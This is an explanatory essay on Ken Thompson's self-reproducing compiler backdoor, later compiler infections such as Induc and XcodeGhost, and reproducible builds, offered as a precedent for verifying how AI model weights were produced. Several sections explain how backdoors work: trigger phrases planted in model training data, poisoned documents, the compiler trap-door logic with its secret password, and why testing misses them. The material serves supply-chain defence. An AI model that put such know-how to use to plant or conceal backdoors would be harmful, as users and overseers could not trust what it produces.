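# The trusting-trust compiler attack and reproducible builds as a precedent for the provenance of AI models

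## What does it mean to trust a program or a model that you cannot read?

The trusting-trust attack hides malicious behaviour in software so that nobody can find it by reading the code its programmers wrote. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson (1984) described a compiler (the program that turns written code into something a computer can run) that plants a secret way into other programs, although nothing in the compiler's own code shows it. "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself," he concluded. Almost nobody creates all of their own software, but engineers have since developed ways, including reproducible builds, to check at least that a program came from its published code.

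Trained AI models raise a similar problem in a harder form. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers (up to billions or more) that training sets, and a person cannot tell what the model will do by looking at them. Anyone who runs a model relies on somebody's account of how it was made, which may be incomplete or false. Engineers ask whether a program really came from the inputs its maker declares, and the same question makes sense for models. It is much less clear that the engineers' methods for answering it still work.

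### Source code, compilers and binaries

Programmers write source code, which is text in a programming language such as C. *A Whirlwind Tutorial on Creating Really Teensy ELF Executables for Linux*, a guide to making very small programs, takes this line as its starting point:

`int main(void) { return 42; }`

The program returns the number 42 to the operating system and stops. A compiler translates the line into a binary, the machine code that the computer runs. On the tutorial author's machine, the compiler gcc turned these 29 characters into a 3,998-byte file, most of it start-up code and bookkeeping for the operating system.

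Instructions in a binary are numbers. In the tutorial's handwritten version of the program, the five bytes BB 2A 00 00 00 are the instruction that puts 42 into one of the processor's internal slots. (2A is 42 in hexadecimal, or base 16.) Changing 2A to 2B makes the program return 43. The source has not changed, so a person who reads only the source will still expect 42. By building the file by hand, the author got it down to 91 bytes and could account for every one, but nobody attempts this with a program as large as a web browser.

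People review source because programmers write it for other people to read and edit. It has meaningful names, comments and a visible structure, most of which the compiler discards. The processor needs the binary, which humans do not normally view, as Wheeler (2010) notes in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. Wheeler finds it impractical to compare a compiler's binary with its source, because compilers are large, complex and always changing. A tool to do the comparison would be about as complicated as a compiler itself, and it would have to account for the ways modern compilers rearrange code for speed.

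Anyone can inspect the source of free and open-source software, but the project Reproducible Builds points out that distributors ship most software already compiled, with no way for users to confirm that the compiled program matches the source. Users who compile the source themselves are protected against an attacker who swapped the finished file, but not against a corrupt compiler, which was Thompson's point.

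### Training in the same terms

A training run produces a model's weights, and nobody writes them by hand. Developers prepare the run by gathering training data, writing training code and choosing settings, such as how many weights the model has and how far each correction should move them. They also fix a random seed, a number that determines the "random" choices in the run, including the starting values of the weights and the order in which the data arrive.

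A model with a single weight is enough to show the mechanism. Let the model multiply its input x by the weight w, and let the training data consist of one example: for input 2, the right answer y is 6. Suppose the seed gives a starting weight of 1. The model then answers 2, which is 4 too low, and the training code corrects the weight by a rule that reduces the squared error:

w ← w − 0.1 × 2x(wx − y)

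The developer sets the step size, which is 0.1 here. Applying the rule three times takes the weight from 1 to 2.6, then 2.92, then 2.984. If the developer stops there, 2.984 is the model. With a different seed, the weight might start at 2, and three steps would take it to 2.992. Both models roughly multiply by three, but their files are different.

Large models learn by corrections of this general sort, over enormous numbers of examples and as many as millions of steps. Their developers usually train them in stages, with a long general run first and shorter ones afterwards to adapt the model to particular tasks. Each later stage takes the previous stage's checkpoint (the saved weights) as a further input. The toolchain, meaning all the software that turns inputs into an artifact, is also far bigger than a C compiler. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI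 Systems*, assembled a reference set of 48 open-source projects that cover the work from collecting data to serving a finished model. Including their dependencies, these projects contain 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code.

A reader can see at a glance what a lone weight of 2.984 does, but not what billions of weights do together. Large models are also harder to read than binaries. An expert with time and the right tools can work through machine code instruction by instruction, because each instruction has a definite meaning, whereas a single weight in a large model has no meaning that anyone can look up. Cesarano and Monperrus accordingly separate "symbolic" artifacts such as scripts and software packages, whose behaviour a reviewer can work out from their contents or by regenerating them from source, from "trained" ones, whose behaviour nobody can infer by inspection alone.

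### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. Changing a single bit of the file changes the hash completely, and no one has a feasible way to find two different files with the same hash. *Cryptographic hash function*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, therefore describes the hash as a fingerprint of the file.

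A digital signature is a value that the holder of a private key computes from a file, usually from its hash, and that anyone can check with the matching public key. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, a valid signature assures the recipient that the claimed signer signed the file and that nobody has modified it since.

By comparing hashes, two strangers can check whether they hold the same file without sending it to each other. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 256 bits whether the input is a single byte or many gigabytes, according to *Cryptographic Hash Function*, a reference page from the engineering association IEEE. The hash of a model's weights is therefore the same length as the hash of the program that returns 42. Neither a hash nor a signature shows how a file was made. Whoever altered the program to return 43 can hash and sign the altered file as easily as an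 honest publisher can. Cesarano and Monperrus likewise observe that a model checkpoint's hash authenticates the file but does not show how it was produced.

### Backdoors and triggers

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone planted to appear only under a condition they chose, called the trigger. Wheeler calls the part that does the damage the payload. In a login program, the trigger could be a particular password, and the payload could be code that lets anyone who enters that password log in as any user. In a model, the trigger could be a phrase. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026), an ETH Zurich study of how openness affects a model's security, gives the example of an adversary who posts text on a forum, hoping that a developer will train a model on it and that the model will then misbehave whenever the phrase appears in its input.

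Ordinary testing rarely finds a backdoor, because the tester does not know the trigger. Eight lower-case letters make about 209 billion possible passwords, and trying them all at a thousand a second would take more than six years. If the trigger is a phrase of a dozen words in any language, there are far more possibilities.

### Correspondence and harmlessness

An artifact, such as an executable or a file of weights, has correspondence if it is exactly what its declared recipe and inputs produce. Wheeler's doctoral dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010), defines it by behaviour instead. There, an executable corresponds to its source if it always behaves as the source specifies, so long as the machine running it behaves correctly. Wheeler calls an executable that does not correspond to its source "corrupted", and "maliciously corrupted" if someone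 made it so on purpose.

The behavioural meaning is closer to what users care about, but the exact one is far easier to check. No general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs behave alike, whereas a computer can compare two files bit for bit in moments. But a build that writes the current time into its output fails the exact comparison on every run, even though nothing that matters has changed. And if the recipe specifies a corrupt compiler that inserts a backdoor, the program with the backdoor will match, so a match means little until someone has also checked where the compiler came from.

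Even a perfect match leaves open whether the artifact is safe, as two cases make plain.

A program can match its source exactly and still be dangerous if the source is malicious. Suppose a developer writes a login program that accepts a secret second password, and an uncompromised compiler translates it correctly. Everyone who repeats the build gets an identical file, and every copy accepts the secret password. A reviewer can catch this by reading the source. The match between source and program makes that review useful, because it assures the reviewer that the code they read is the code people run.

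The other is a tampered build of clean source. Early in 2026 attackers compromised a dependency in the build pipeline of LiteLLM, an open-source tool through which applications call AI models, and published a release that stole cloud credentials and other secrets. Cesarano and Monperrus report that the release still carried valid signatures because the project's legitimate build system had produced it. Reading the source does not reveal this type of attack, because the source is clean. Rebuilding the same source on a clean machine can expose the tampering by producing a different file, provided that honest builds are identical to one another. Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* formally requires that any party be able to recreate the file bit for bit from the same source, environment and instructions.

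Both cases can occur with models. A developer may follow the published procedure exactly, but on data to which someone has added a few poisoned documents. The weights then match the dataset, but the dataset itself is compromised. Or an attacker who controls the training computers may release weights that the published data would never have produced.

Trusting a program or model that you cannot read means accepting two claims, each of which needs its own evidence. The first is that someone competent examined the inputs and found nothing wrong with them, and the second is that the program or model was produced from those inputs. If a model's developer publishes neither the weights nor the data, users can't test either claim and have only the developer's word for both.

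### The parallel, and where it may fail

In the comparison between software and models, the data, training code, settings and seed correspond to source code, and the weights correspond to the binary.

| | Software | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| What people supply | Source code | Training data, training code, settings, random seed |
| What happens to it | Compilation | A training run |
| Toolchain | Compiler, libraries | Machine-learning framework, libraries, chip drivers |
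| What the user receives | Binary | Weights |
| What correspondence means | The binary is exactly what the declared source and toolchain produce | The weights are exactly what the declared data, code, settings, seed and toolchain produce |

The analogy between compilers and AI models may fail in three places. If it held completely, the defences that engineers built for compilers would work for models with little more than a change of terminology.

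1. Can anyone read the inputs? A reviewer can usually connect a line of source to something the program does. Most of the commonly used models come without their training data, and where developers do publish it, Zingg and colleagues judge it too vast for people or automated tools to inspect in enough depth. They add that a model may produce unsafe output even if its data contain no backdoor whatever, so a clean verdict on the inputs would settle less than it does for a program.

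2. Can anyone repeat the process? Compiling is cheap, and with some care it gives the same bits each time. Few organisations could afford to train a large model a second time merely to check it. Cesarano and Monperrus go further and call training "inherently non-reproducible", partly because chips working in parallel do not always add numbers in the same order, and rounding makes the order matter. "Inherently" looks too strong. According to Zingg and colleagues, verifiable training, a family of methods for checking that weights came from the published data and procedure, has worked on models of about a billion weights, although it puts a heavy computing burden on the checker and is not yet efficient enough for the largest models.

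3. Does "the same result" have a meaning? For binaries it means the same bits, and comparing two hashes settles the matter. Two honest training runs can finish with slightly different weights, much as the one-weight model finished at 2.984 or 2.992, and a hash mismatch is then no evidence of tampering. A checker could agree to accept weights that are close enough. She would have to decide how close, and a backdoor that took only a few poisoned documents to plant might fit inside whatever margin she allowed.

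## How can a compiler hide a backdoor that its source code does not contain?

A compiler is itself a program that has to be compiled. A C compiler written in C is self-hosting, meaning that an older version compiles each new one. The binary people use therefore depends on both the readable source and an older binary that they can't read. Thompson's attack puts a backdoor in the older binary and makes every later binary inherit it. He built up to the attack in three stages, the first two of which are harmless.

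### A program that prints itself

Thompson and his friends at college used to compete to write the shortest program that prints its own source code. The obvious approach fails, because a program that held a full copy of its own text would need a copy of that copy, and so on without end. The solution is to use one piece of text twice, once as an instruction and once as the material that the instruction works on. It can be done in English:

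Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who obeys this ends up with the same line again. Programmers call a program of this kind a quine, and in the language Python it fits on one line:

`s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)`

The first half stores text under the name s. The second half prints that text, replacing the marker %r with a quoted copy of the text.

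Thompson's version was in C and much longer. Another program could easily write it, and it could carry any amount of extra text, which it would copy along with the rest. He needed both properties later. In his example the extra text was a comment, but it could also be a backdoor.

### A fact that only the binary holds

C programmers write some invisible characters as a backslash and a letter, so that `\n` stands for a new line. Suppose that a compiler's developers want to add `\v`, for a vertical tab. The natural line to add to the compiler's source is this one:

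`if(c == 'v') return('\v');`

The existing compiler rejects it, because it has no meaning yet for `\v`. The developers look up the character's code, which is 11, and write this instead:

`if(c == 'v') return(11);`

They compile that version and install the result. The new compiler accepts the original line, so they can put it back in the source. The number 11 no longer appears there, but each compiler passes it on to the next one it builds. Thompson called this as close to a "learning" program as he had seen. Nothing about it is malicious, and a reader of the source would not think anything was missing.

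### The Trojan horse

In the last stage, Thompson used the same method to hide something harmful. The target was `login`, the Unix program that checks passwords. His altered compiler worked like this:

```
compile(source):
    if source is the login program:
        add "also accept the secret password" to source
    if source is the compiler:
        add both of these "if" blocks to source
    return translate(source)
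```

The first block alone would be easy to find by reading the compiler's source. The second block lets the attacker delete both blocks from that source. It has to insert its own text, so it needs the self-printing trick.

Call the clean source S, and the source with the two blocks added S+. The attacker compiles S+ once with an honest compiler and installs the result, then puts S back as the official source. From then on:

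```
honest(S+)   = infected
infected(S)  = translate(S+) = infected
```

When the infected compiler compiles its own clean source code, S, it first inserts the backdoor code to make S+, which then compiles to the same infected binary. Developers can therefore read every line of S, find nothing wrong and rebuild the compiler repeatedly without removing the backdoor. If they use the infected compiler to rebuild `login` from clean source, the new `login` accepts the secret password.

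### Where the idea came from

Thompson wrote that he had first read of the idea in an Air Force critique of Multics, an early operating system, and asked readers to help him find the document. It was *Multics Security Evaluation* (Karger and Schell, 1974), in which two officers reported on a study of the system's weaknesses that ran from March 1972 to June 1973.

Karger and Schell had altered Multics binaries directly to insert "trap doors", their term for backdoors. Such a change does not appear in the source, but it disappears when someone recompiles the altered module. They pointed out that a trap door in the compiler would avoid this problem. Multics programmers used PL/I, and the PL/I compiler was itself written in PL/I, so an altered compiler could insert a trap door into the operating system when compiling it and reinsert its own when compiling itself. They estimated that this would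 cost perhaps five times as much as their other attacks, and added that a foreign agent would think little of spending several hundred times as much.

Karger and Schell only proposed the compiler trap door, but they did test whether a manufacturer would unknowingly distribute an ordinary one. They put a disarmed trap door into the development system at MIT, and Honeywell, the manufacturer, delivered it to the Pentagon. In *Thirty Years Later* (2002), they say that it stayed hidden until about a year after their report came out, although the report had hinted at it. They also say that they sent Thompson a copy of the report after his paper appeared, and that he corrected the citation in a reprint.

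### The code itself

Thompson gave his lecture in October 1983, and the paper appeared in August 1984. It mentions "the actual bug I planted in the compiler" but does not include the working code or say where he had used it, so for nearly forty years readers could not check his claim against the code. At a conference in March 2023, someone jokingly asked whether he had a backdoor in every copy of Linux. He said no, and added that he still had the code and that nobody had ever asked him for it.

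Russ Cox, who works on the programming language Go, asked Ken Thompson for the code of his compiler backdoor. In October 2023, Cox published it in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* and ran it on an emulated copy of Sixth Edition Unix. The code consists of 99 lines of C and a 20-line script. Cox had expected it to work on a complicated internal representation of the program, but it is plain text substitution. Each time the compiler reads a line of source, the hidden code compares the line with a few fixed strings.

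In `login` it looks for a line that begins `namep = crypt(pwbuf);`, which scrambles the password that the user has typed. It adds a few instructions to the end of that line. If the user typed "codenih", they skip to the end of both the scrambled password and the stored one, so that the comparison that follows finds no difference. ("Nih" stands for "not invented here".)

To find the compiler, the code looks for three lines in order. One of them, `while(getline()) {`, could occur in many programs, so the code accepts it only after finding a more distinctive line. By the time it has found all three, the code has inserted a call to itself and added its entire text to the end of the compiler's source. It stores that text as a list of character codes, as Thompson's self-printing program does. It also switches itself off when a programmer uses an option that displays the source partway through compilation,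 because the additions would be visible.

Cox built the compiler in three ways:

| Compiler used | Source compiled | Size of the resulting compiler |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Clean | 10,724 bytes |
| Honest | Clean source plus the hidden code | 12,918 bytes |
| Infected | Clean | 12,918 bytes |

The two larger files differed in six bytes, because the compiler records the name of the source file in its output and Cox had used two names. After one more round of compiling, they were identical. He then installed the infected compiler, rebuilt both the compiler and `login` from clean source, and logged in to the administrator's account with the password "codenih".

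That shows that the attack works, and the date of the code is also fairly certain. The code could not have worked on the Fifth Edition of Unix, from June 1974, because that version's compiler did not process its own source in the way the attack requires. The files are dated June 1975. The same files were on an old tape that Thompson's colleague Dennis Ritchie gave to a Unix archive in 1997, so the evidence for the date does not depend on Thompson's copy alone.

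The evidence that Thompson used the code against anyone is testimony. In 2023 he said he had let people take the infected compiler "in a very controlled sense" and had watched to see if they found the backdoor. Cox, comparing several accounts, concludes that the PWB group at Bell Labs took it and that the backdoor reached their `login` program as well. Thompson said the group broke the backdoor without finding out what it was, but John Mashey, who worked in the group, describes discovering it and overhearing Thompson discuss it.

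The accounts agree that a bug gave the backdoor away. The hidden text grew by one null byte each time the compiler compiled itself, and somebody noticed that the binary was getting bigger. (Cox points out that Unix rounded file sizes up to an even number, so the file must have grown by two bytes every second time.) Thompson did not keep the buggy version, so nobody can check this part of the story directly.

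There is also a rumour that the backdoor got out of Bell Labs. The Jargon File, a dictionary of hacker slang, repeats a report that someone used it to log in at another company as "kt". Thompson denies it, and Cox calls the story false because the code accepts the secret password only for accounts that already exist. Cox's argument assumes that the released version treated `login` as the surviving one does. That is likely, but it can't be confirmed because the buggy version is lost.

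### What the attack needs

The infected compiler must recognize both the program under attack and the compiler's own source. Thompson's code compares exact characters, so one extra space in the middle of `namep = crypt(pwbuf);` would have kept the backdoor out of `login`. A similar edit to one of the lines it looks for in the compiler could have ended the infection. An attacker can choose looser patterns, but then the compiler may alter other programs and cause errors that people will investigate. Cox also wrote a modern version for the Go compiler, which looks for the name of a package and the start of one function. Those probably change less often than a line in the middle of a routine, but a programmer could rewrite them too.

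The payload must also survive changes to the source around it. Thompson's inserted code uses the compiler's own variables, such as `line`, which holds the text just read. If the developers renamed that variable, the patterns would still match, but the next build would stop with an error about code that does not appear in the source. Cox's Go version avoids a similar problem by including its own routines for searching and replacing text, because the part of the compiler it infects does not load the standard ones. The payload must also be copied exactly. The PWB group noticed the backdoor because of a one-byte copying error.

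Finally, an infected compiler must build every new version, because one build by a clean outside compiler removes the backdoor. The PWB group may have got rid of it this way. According to thaliaarchi's personal notes on the attack, *Trusting Trust*, someone there rebuilt the compiler from assembly language, a notation close to machine code, and accidentally produced a clean version. Rebuilding that way works only if the assembler is clean, and Karger and Schell had already warned that an assembler could carry the same kind of trap door.

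Cox argues that a backdoor of this sort cannot hide in the Go compiler, because the Go team never requires a version to compile itself. Anyone can start from Go 1.4, whose compiler is written in C, use it to build version 1.5, use that to build 1.6, and so on up to the present. This still requires some trust, since a corrupt C compiler could in principle infect Go 1.4. But the attacker would have had to tamper with whichever C compiler the checker chose, and the infection would have to survive every later version of Go. David Wheeler's diverse double-compiling, a test that rebuilds a compiler from its source through a second, unrelated compiler and compares the result with the original, also relies on a compiler from outside the lineage.

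### Induc: a virus that spread through compilers

In August 2009 a Russian programmer, Aleksandr Alekseev, found a virus in programs built with Delphi, a development tool based on the language Pascal. According to *A short history of Induc*, published on Securelist by the antivirus company Kaspersky, an infected program looked for Delphi 4, 5, 6 or 7 on the computer where it ran. If it found one, it copied the source of a standard library called SysConst, added its own code, compiled the result and deleted the altered source. Every program that the developer compiled afterwards contained the virus. Securelist's *Induc, the innovative file infector* shows the opening of the virus's code, which stores its own text as a list of 24 strings, the same self-reproduction technique as Thompson's first stage.

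The Induc virus had probably been spreading for most of a year before it was detected. Infected versions of a popular media player and a messaging program were circulating, and some software vendors had put infected programs on their lists of files known to be safe. ESET's *W32/Induc.A FAQ* (2009) counted more than four thousand infected samples that were themselves malicious programs, compiled with infected copies of Delphi. The virus did nothing except spread, and only on computers with Delphi. In *How clean is clean?*, Schouwenberg (2009) says he thinks this is why automated analysis missed it, and adds that the code was easy to see for anyone who looked.

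Induc easily identified its target because it looked for a particular product and file name. The target also rarely changed, since few developers ever edit a standard library. But Induc never modified the compiler program itself, so a developer could compile the original SysConst source with the same compiler and get a clean library. ESET gives this as one way to repair Delphi. After this repair, Induc could return only if somebody ran another infected program. With Thompson's compiler, the same repair would reproduce the backdoor.

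Schouwenberg calls Thompson's attack "slightly more complex" than Induc, which understates this difference. ESET says that Induc's author almost certainly knew Thompson's paper. That may be right, but the only evidence ESET gives is the resemblance between the two attacks.

Criminals adopted the technique, at least in part, although Securelist had doubted in 2009 that they would, because they had simpler ones. In *Win32/Induc.C*, Lipovský (2011) analysed a version that infected a library included in every Delphi program and then restored the library's source file to its original state, so a developer who checked that file would have found it clean. The new version also downloaded other malware, including a program that stole passwords. It could spread without the compiler too, by infecting any program of suitable size on a USB stick, even one not built with Delphi.

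### XcodeGhost: a tampered compiler with no descendants

In September 2015 researchers found altered copies of Xcode, Apple's official tool for building iPhone apps, on a Chinese file-sharing service run by Baidu. According to *Novel Malware XcodeGhost Modifies Xcode, Infects Apple iOS Apps*, from the security company Palo Alto Networks, someone had added a malicious file to the installer in a place where Xcode looks for system components by default. Developers who used these copies built infected apps from clean source code, and at least two of the apps passed Apple's review.

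Vice's *The Fortnite Trial Is Exposing Details About the Biggest iPhone Hack* reports that 128 million customers had downloaded more than 2,500 affected apps, according to Apple emails that came out in a later court case.

XcodeGhost worked without meeting any of the three conditions. It did not have to identify a particular program, because it went into whatever the developer was building. It did not have to survive changes to Xcode's source, because app developers don't compile Xcode. It had no lineage, since each infected copy was downloaded rather than produced by another infected copy. The remedy was therefore simple. Apple told developers to check the signature on their copy and, if the check failed, to download a clean one and recompile their apps, according to MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Steps for Developers to Validate Xcode Following Malware Attack* (2015). Apple also said that developers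 must have deliberately turned off a protection to install the counterfeit, as quoted in The Loop's *Apple posts official XcodeGhost malware FAQ* (2015).

Apple could offer this remedy because it still had a clean compiler. If Apple's own build of Xcode had been tampered with, the official download would have included the tampering and still had a valid signature. Self-reproduction matters most in that situation, when everybody regards the infected compiler as genuine and its makers use it to build the next version. An attacker who only wants to infect many apps for a while doesn't need self-reproduction.

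### Trusting the people

Below the title of his paper, Thompson asked how far anyone should trust a claim that a program contains no Trojan horse. He answered, "Perhaps it is more important to trust the people who wrote the software." He did not think a better compiler would solve the problem. He wrote that he could have attacked an assembler or processor microcode instead, and that such a bug would be harder to detect at lower levels.

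In the rest of the lecture, Thompson criticised the press for making heroes of young hackers, and said that breaking into a computer should carry the same stigma as breaking into a neighbour's house. This follows from his argument, because users who can't check the code depend on the honesty of whoever had a chance to tamper with it.

The people who wrote a program are only some of those who had a chance to tamper with it. Most of the developers who wrote the XcodeGhost apps were honest, as were those who wrote Xcode. The attacker was whoever repackaged the Xcode installer. The developers of the media player that carried the Induc virus were honest too, but a user who rightly trusted them would still have installed the virus.

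Thompson also said that no amount of scrutiny of source code would protect anyone from untrusted code. His attack proves this for people who only read the source, but it does not show that every check must fail. The size of his own compiler's binary exposed the backdoor.

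## What do reproducible builds and tiny starting programs prove?

Intruders injected malicious code into Orion, a product of the American software company SolarWinds, at build time while leaving its source clean, as happened to LiteLLM several years later. The news broke in December 2020. According to Lamb and Zacchiroli in *Reproducible Builds*, the attack caused a severe data breach across several branches of the US government, and the literature describes 174 similar attacks.

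A rebuild on a clean machine could have exposed the added code. SolarWinds could have tried this, but its customers could not, because they did not have the source. Lamb and Zacchiroli therefore limit the method to software whose source is widely available.

### Rebuilding as evidence

Anyone who repeats a reproducible build gets the same bits, but this proves nothing about a particular file until someone does the rebuild. The Open Source Security Foundation's glossary entry *Reproducible Build* therefore reserves the term "verified reproducible build" for a result that others have independently reproduced.

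Debian, a Linux distribution, compiles more than 30,000 software packages. The machine that builds a package also writes a `.buildinfo` file, which lists the source version, the version of every tool the build needs, and the hash of the result. Anyone with a suitable computer can act as a rebuilder by installing the same versions, building the package again and comparing the hashes. If the hashes differ, either the build is not reproducible or someone has tampered with one of the machines. Rebuilders can sign and publish their hashes so that users can check a download without building anything.

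Suppose an attacker has taken over Debian's build machine and five outsiders rebuild every package. The five rebuilt files share a hash that differs from Debian's, so a user who compares the hashes before installing will reject Debian's file. Lamb and Zacchiroli suggest believing the hash that at least half of the builders report, which would force the attacker to take over half of them. One honest rebuilder is enough to reveal a mismatch, but not to show which file is bad.

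### Why honest builds differ

The alarm is useful only if honest builds agree, and ordinary builds often don't. Some pick up details of the machine they run on, such as the clock or the name of a folder. Others do their work in an order that changes from one run to the next. Lamb and Zacchiroli describe these causes and their remedies:

| Cause | How it changes the file | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Build date | The C instruction `__DATE__` inserts today's date | Leave the date out, or make tools read a fixed one from a setting called `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH` |
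| Build path | `__FILE__` inserts the source file's location, such as a folder named after the developer | New options in the compiler GCC that record relative paths |
| File order | The operating system lists the files in a folder in no guaranteed order | Sort the list |
| Archive details | `.tar` and `.zip` files store each file's owner and time | Set a fixed owner and time |
| Data structures | Perl's hash tables return their entries in an undefined order | Sort the entries |
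| Parallelism | The build writes results in whatever order the parallel tasks finish | Sort the results before writing them |
| Unused memory | Leftover bytes end up in the gaps between pieces of data | Fill the gaps with zeros |

Build dates are by far the most common reason that two builds of the same source code differ. They are also nearly useless as information, because anyone can build an old version of a program today.

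The developers of Bitcoin and the Tor browser first dealt with these problems by building inside a sealed environment that looks the same on every machine. This slows the build, limits developers' choice of tools and usually leaves the random ordering in place. The Reproducible Builds project preferred to fix the tools so that their output no longer depends on the environment.

To find the faults, Debian's test system builds each package twice in environments that differ in more than 30 ways. For the second build, it sets the clock 18 months ahead, changes the language, the host name and the kernel (the core of the operating system), and reverses the order in which the file system lists files. If the results differ, a tool called diffoscope unpacks both layer by layer and shows the difference in readable form. A person must still work out the cause. In one package that Lamb and Zacchiroli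 show, the two builds wrote the same entries in a different order. Sorting the entries would fix that package, but the fault might be in CMake, a build tool that many other packages use.

### Debian's rule

On 10 May 2026 Debian's release team announced that the distribution "must ship reproducible packages". Packages enter Debian through an area called unstable and then move to testing, which eventually becomes the next release. Gevers (2026) explained in *bits from the release team* that since the previous day the migration software had blocked new packages that rebuilders cannot reproduce, as well as packages already in testing that stop being reproducible. The announcement does not mention older packages that were never reproducible, so these can apparently stay. In a follow-up message, Gevers accepted that there would be exceptions. Maintainers who can't fix a package may file a bug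 report asking for one, and must explain why.

Debian's *Reproducible builds* lists the differences that the release team expects between the original build machine and a rebuilder. They include:

- the system time and uptime;
- the processor model, its load and its number of cores;
- the amount and speed of memory;
- the kernel version and the way it schedules processes;
- the order and timestamps of files;
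- the order in which the machine installs the tools for the build.

A package has to produce the same bits despite all of these. The compiler version is not on the list because the `.buildinfo` file fixes it.

Debian has two kinds of test, and people disagree about which is harder. The stress test compares two builds made for the purpose, while a separate service, reproduce.debian.net, tries to recreate the exact files that Debian distributes. Gevers notes that some people call the service's job "easy", but Nesbitt (2026), in *reproducible builds in language package managers*, calls it the stricter test. The service can copy the original environment, which makes its job easier, but it has to match an existing file built on someone else's machine. Debian's rule uses the service, which seems right because users want to know about the file they install.

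The rates depend on how packages that fail to build are counted. According to OpenNET's *В Debian утверждена обязательная поддержка воспроизводимых сборок пакетов*, a Russian news report on the new rule, rebuilders had reproduced 96.9% of Debian 13's 36,427 source packages for x86-64, the usual PC processor type. For Debian's testing branch, the figure was 94.5% on ARM processors but only 75.7% on x86-64. Only 3% of the x86-64 packages in testing differed from the originals. Another 21% failed to compile, and a failed rebuild is no evidence for or against the original.

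### How well it works elsewhere

Debian has strict policies and has worked on reproducibility for years, so its rates may not carry over to other collections. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025), in *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, tested nixpkgs, the much larger collection behind the package manager Nix. Nix builds each package in a sandbox that hides everything except its declared inputs. The researchers carried out 709,816 package builds from 17 snapshots of nixpkgs dated 2017 to 2023, which took 14,296 hours, and compared the results with the binaries the Nix project had published at the time.

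More than 99% of the packages in every snapshot still built. Between 69% and 91% matched bit for bit in every snapshot except June 2020's, and the rate rose over time. That month, an update to pip, Python's package installer, changed how pip compiled Python files, and the share of Python packages that matched dropped to 6%. By April 2023 it was 98%.

Malka and colleagues searched the mismatches automatically for common causes. They found a build date in 14.8% of them, environment variables and random build IDs in 2.2% each, and details of the machine's operating system in 1.3%. These causes account for about a fifth of the mismatches, and the rest remain unexplained. The researchers also examined 100 randomly chosen fixes. Nobody had mentioned reproducibility in 93 of them, and 76 were routine updates. Deliberate work was more common among the 15 fixes that repaired the most packages. Developers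 had documented the problem in eight of those.

The study shows that reproducible builds can work for large collections without careful curation. But a high reproducibility rate alone gives users little protection. Malka and colleagues say that independent builders need to publish signed hashes and package managers need to check them, and that with few exceptions the infrastructure for this does not exist.

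A build can also stop being reproducible as it ages. In *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem*, Nanni, Malka and colleagues (2026) studied F-Droid, an app store that compiles open-source Android apps itself. They took 18,904 app versions that F-Droid had once reproduced bit for bit, the oldest from 2018, and tried to reproduce them again. They built 15,831 (83.7%), and 94% of those still matched. So they could no longer confirm roughly a fifth of the versions that had once passed.

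Dependencies that had disappeared caused 76% of the failed builds, and missing app source caused another 10%. Going back five years, the researchers could rebuild only about half of the apps. F-Droid had not recorded which version of its build system it used for each app, so the researchers had to guess it from the publication date. Nix packages of similar age did much better, probably because Nix preserves a package's build environment.

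Another weakness of F-Droid's verification server is that F-Droid runs it. An intruder with access to both the build system and the verification server could make a bad file pass. Nanni and colleagues point out that outside operators would make the check much stronger, but none has yet set up a server. Some app developers publish their own binaries, and F-Droid compares its build with theirs before releasing the app. This is better evidence because the two builders are separate.

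### When nobody recorded the recipe

Debian and Nix build their packages centrally and keep the build instructions. Python and JavaScript developers usually build packages on their own machines or on a hosted service, then upload the result to a registry. Cannon (2026), in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI*, notes that PyPI, the main Python registry, still has no defined way to perform reproducible builds. He thinks PyPI could get one without extra work for package publishers.

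*Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) argues that packages must be verifiable as well as reproducible. A package is verifiable if an outsider can start from the published file and find out enough about its source, tools and build commands to make an equivalent copy. The researchers wrote a program that attempts this automatically and ran it on 34,005 packages from PyPI, npm (JavaScript), Crates.io (Rust) and RubyGems (Ruby).

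The program built each package twice, and the two builds were identical for 93% to 100% of packages, depending on the registry. Its builds matched the published files much less often. Among npm packages without a signed record of their build, the program completed a rebuild for 50.9%, and 52.9% of those rebuilds matched, so it confirmed only about 27% of the packages it tried. On Crates.io it confirmed about 65%. Rust packages record the source version they came from, and finding the right version was the program's biggest difficulty for other registries. These figures also count as matches some packages that differed only in archive details or in files that never run.

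Most of the trouble therefore came from missing information. For example, one Python package was originally built with version 3.2.3 of Cython, a tool that generates C code. Nobody had specified which version to use, so the rebuild used 3.2.6 and produced different code. Signed build records raised the confirmed share of the same packages by at most 3.6 percentage points, less than one might expect.

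Another response is to loosen the comparison. Sharma, Baudry and Monperrus (2025), in *Canonicalization for Unreproducible Builds in Java*, collected 12,283 Java files whose rebuilds did not match. They wrote a tool that removes known harmless differences before comparing, and 26.9% of the files then matched, against 9.5% with an existing tool from Google. They warn that a mistake in the removal step could hide a meaningful difference. An exact comparison avoids this risk, which is a good reason to make builds match exactly wherever possible.

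### The compiler that everyone shares

Reproducible Builds' *What's in a build environment?* explains that requiring the same bits from every build environment would be unfeasible, because compilers are part of the environment and change from one version to the next. Rebuilders have to use the declared compiler version, and this does not prevent Thompson's attack. For example, the `.buildinfo` file for Debian's `black` package, a Python tool, specifies GCC 4:10.2.0-1. If that copy of GCC were infected and targeted the package, the rebuilders' hashes would still agree. Matching hashes are good evidence that nobody tampered with an individual build machine, but not that the compiler is clean.

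The Nix study has the same limit. Malka and colleagues downloaded each package's compiler and other dependencies from the Nix project's own store so they could check every package separately. A corrupt compiler in that store would not have caused a mismatch.

Wheeler's diverse double-compiling deals with this by using a second, unrelated compiler, while bootstrapping starts from a program small enough for a person to read in full.

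### From 250 MB to 357 bytes

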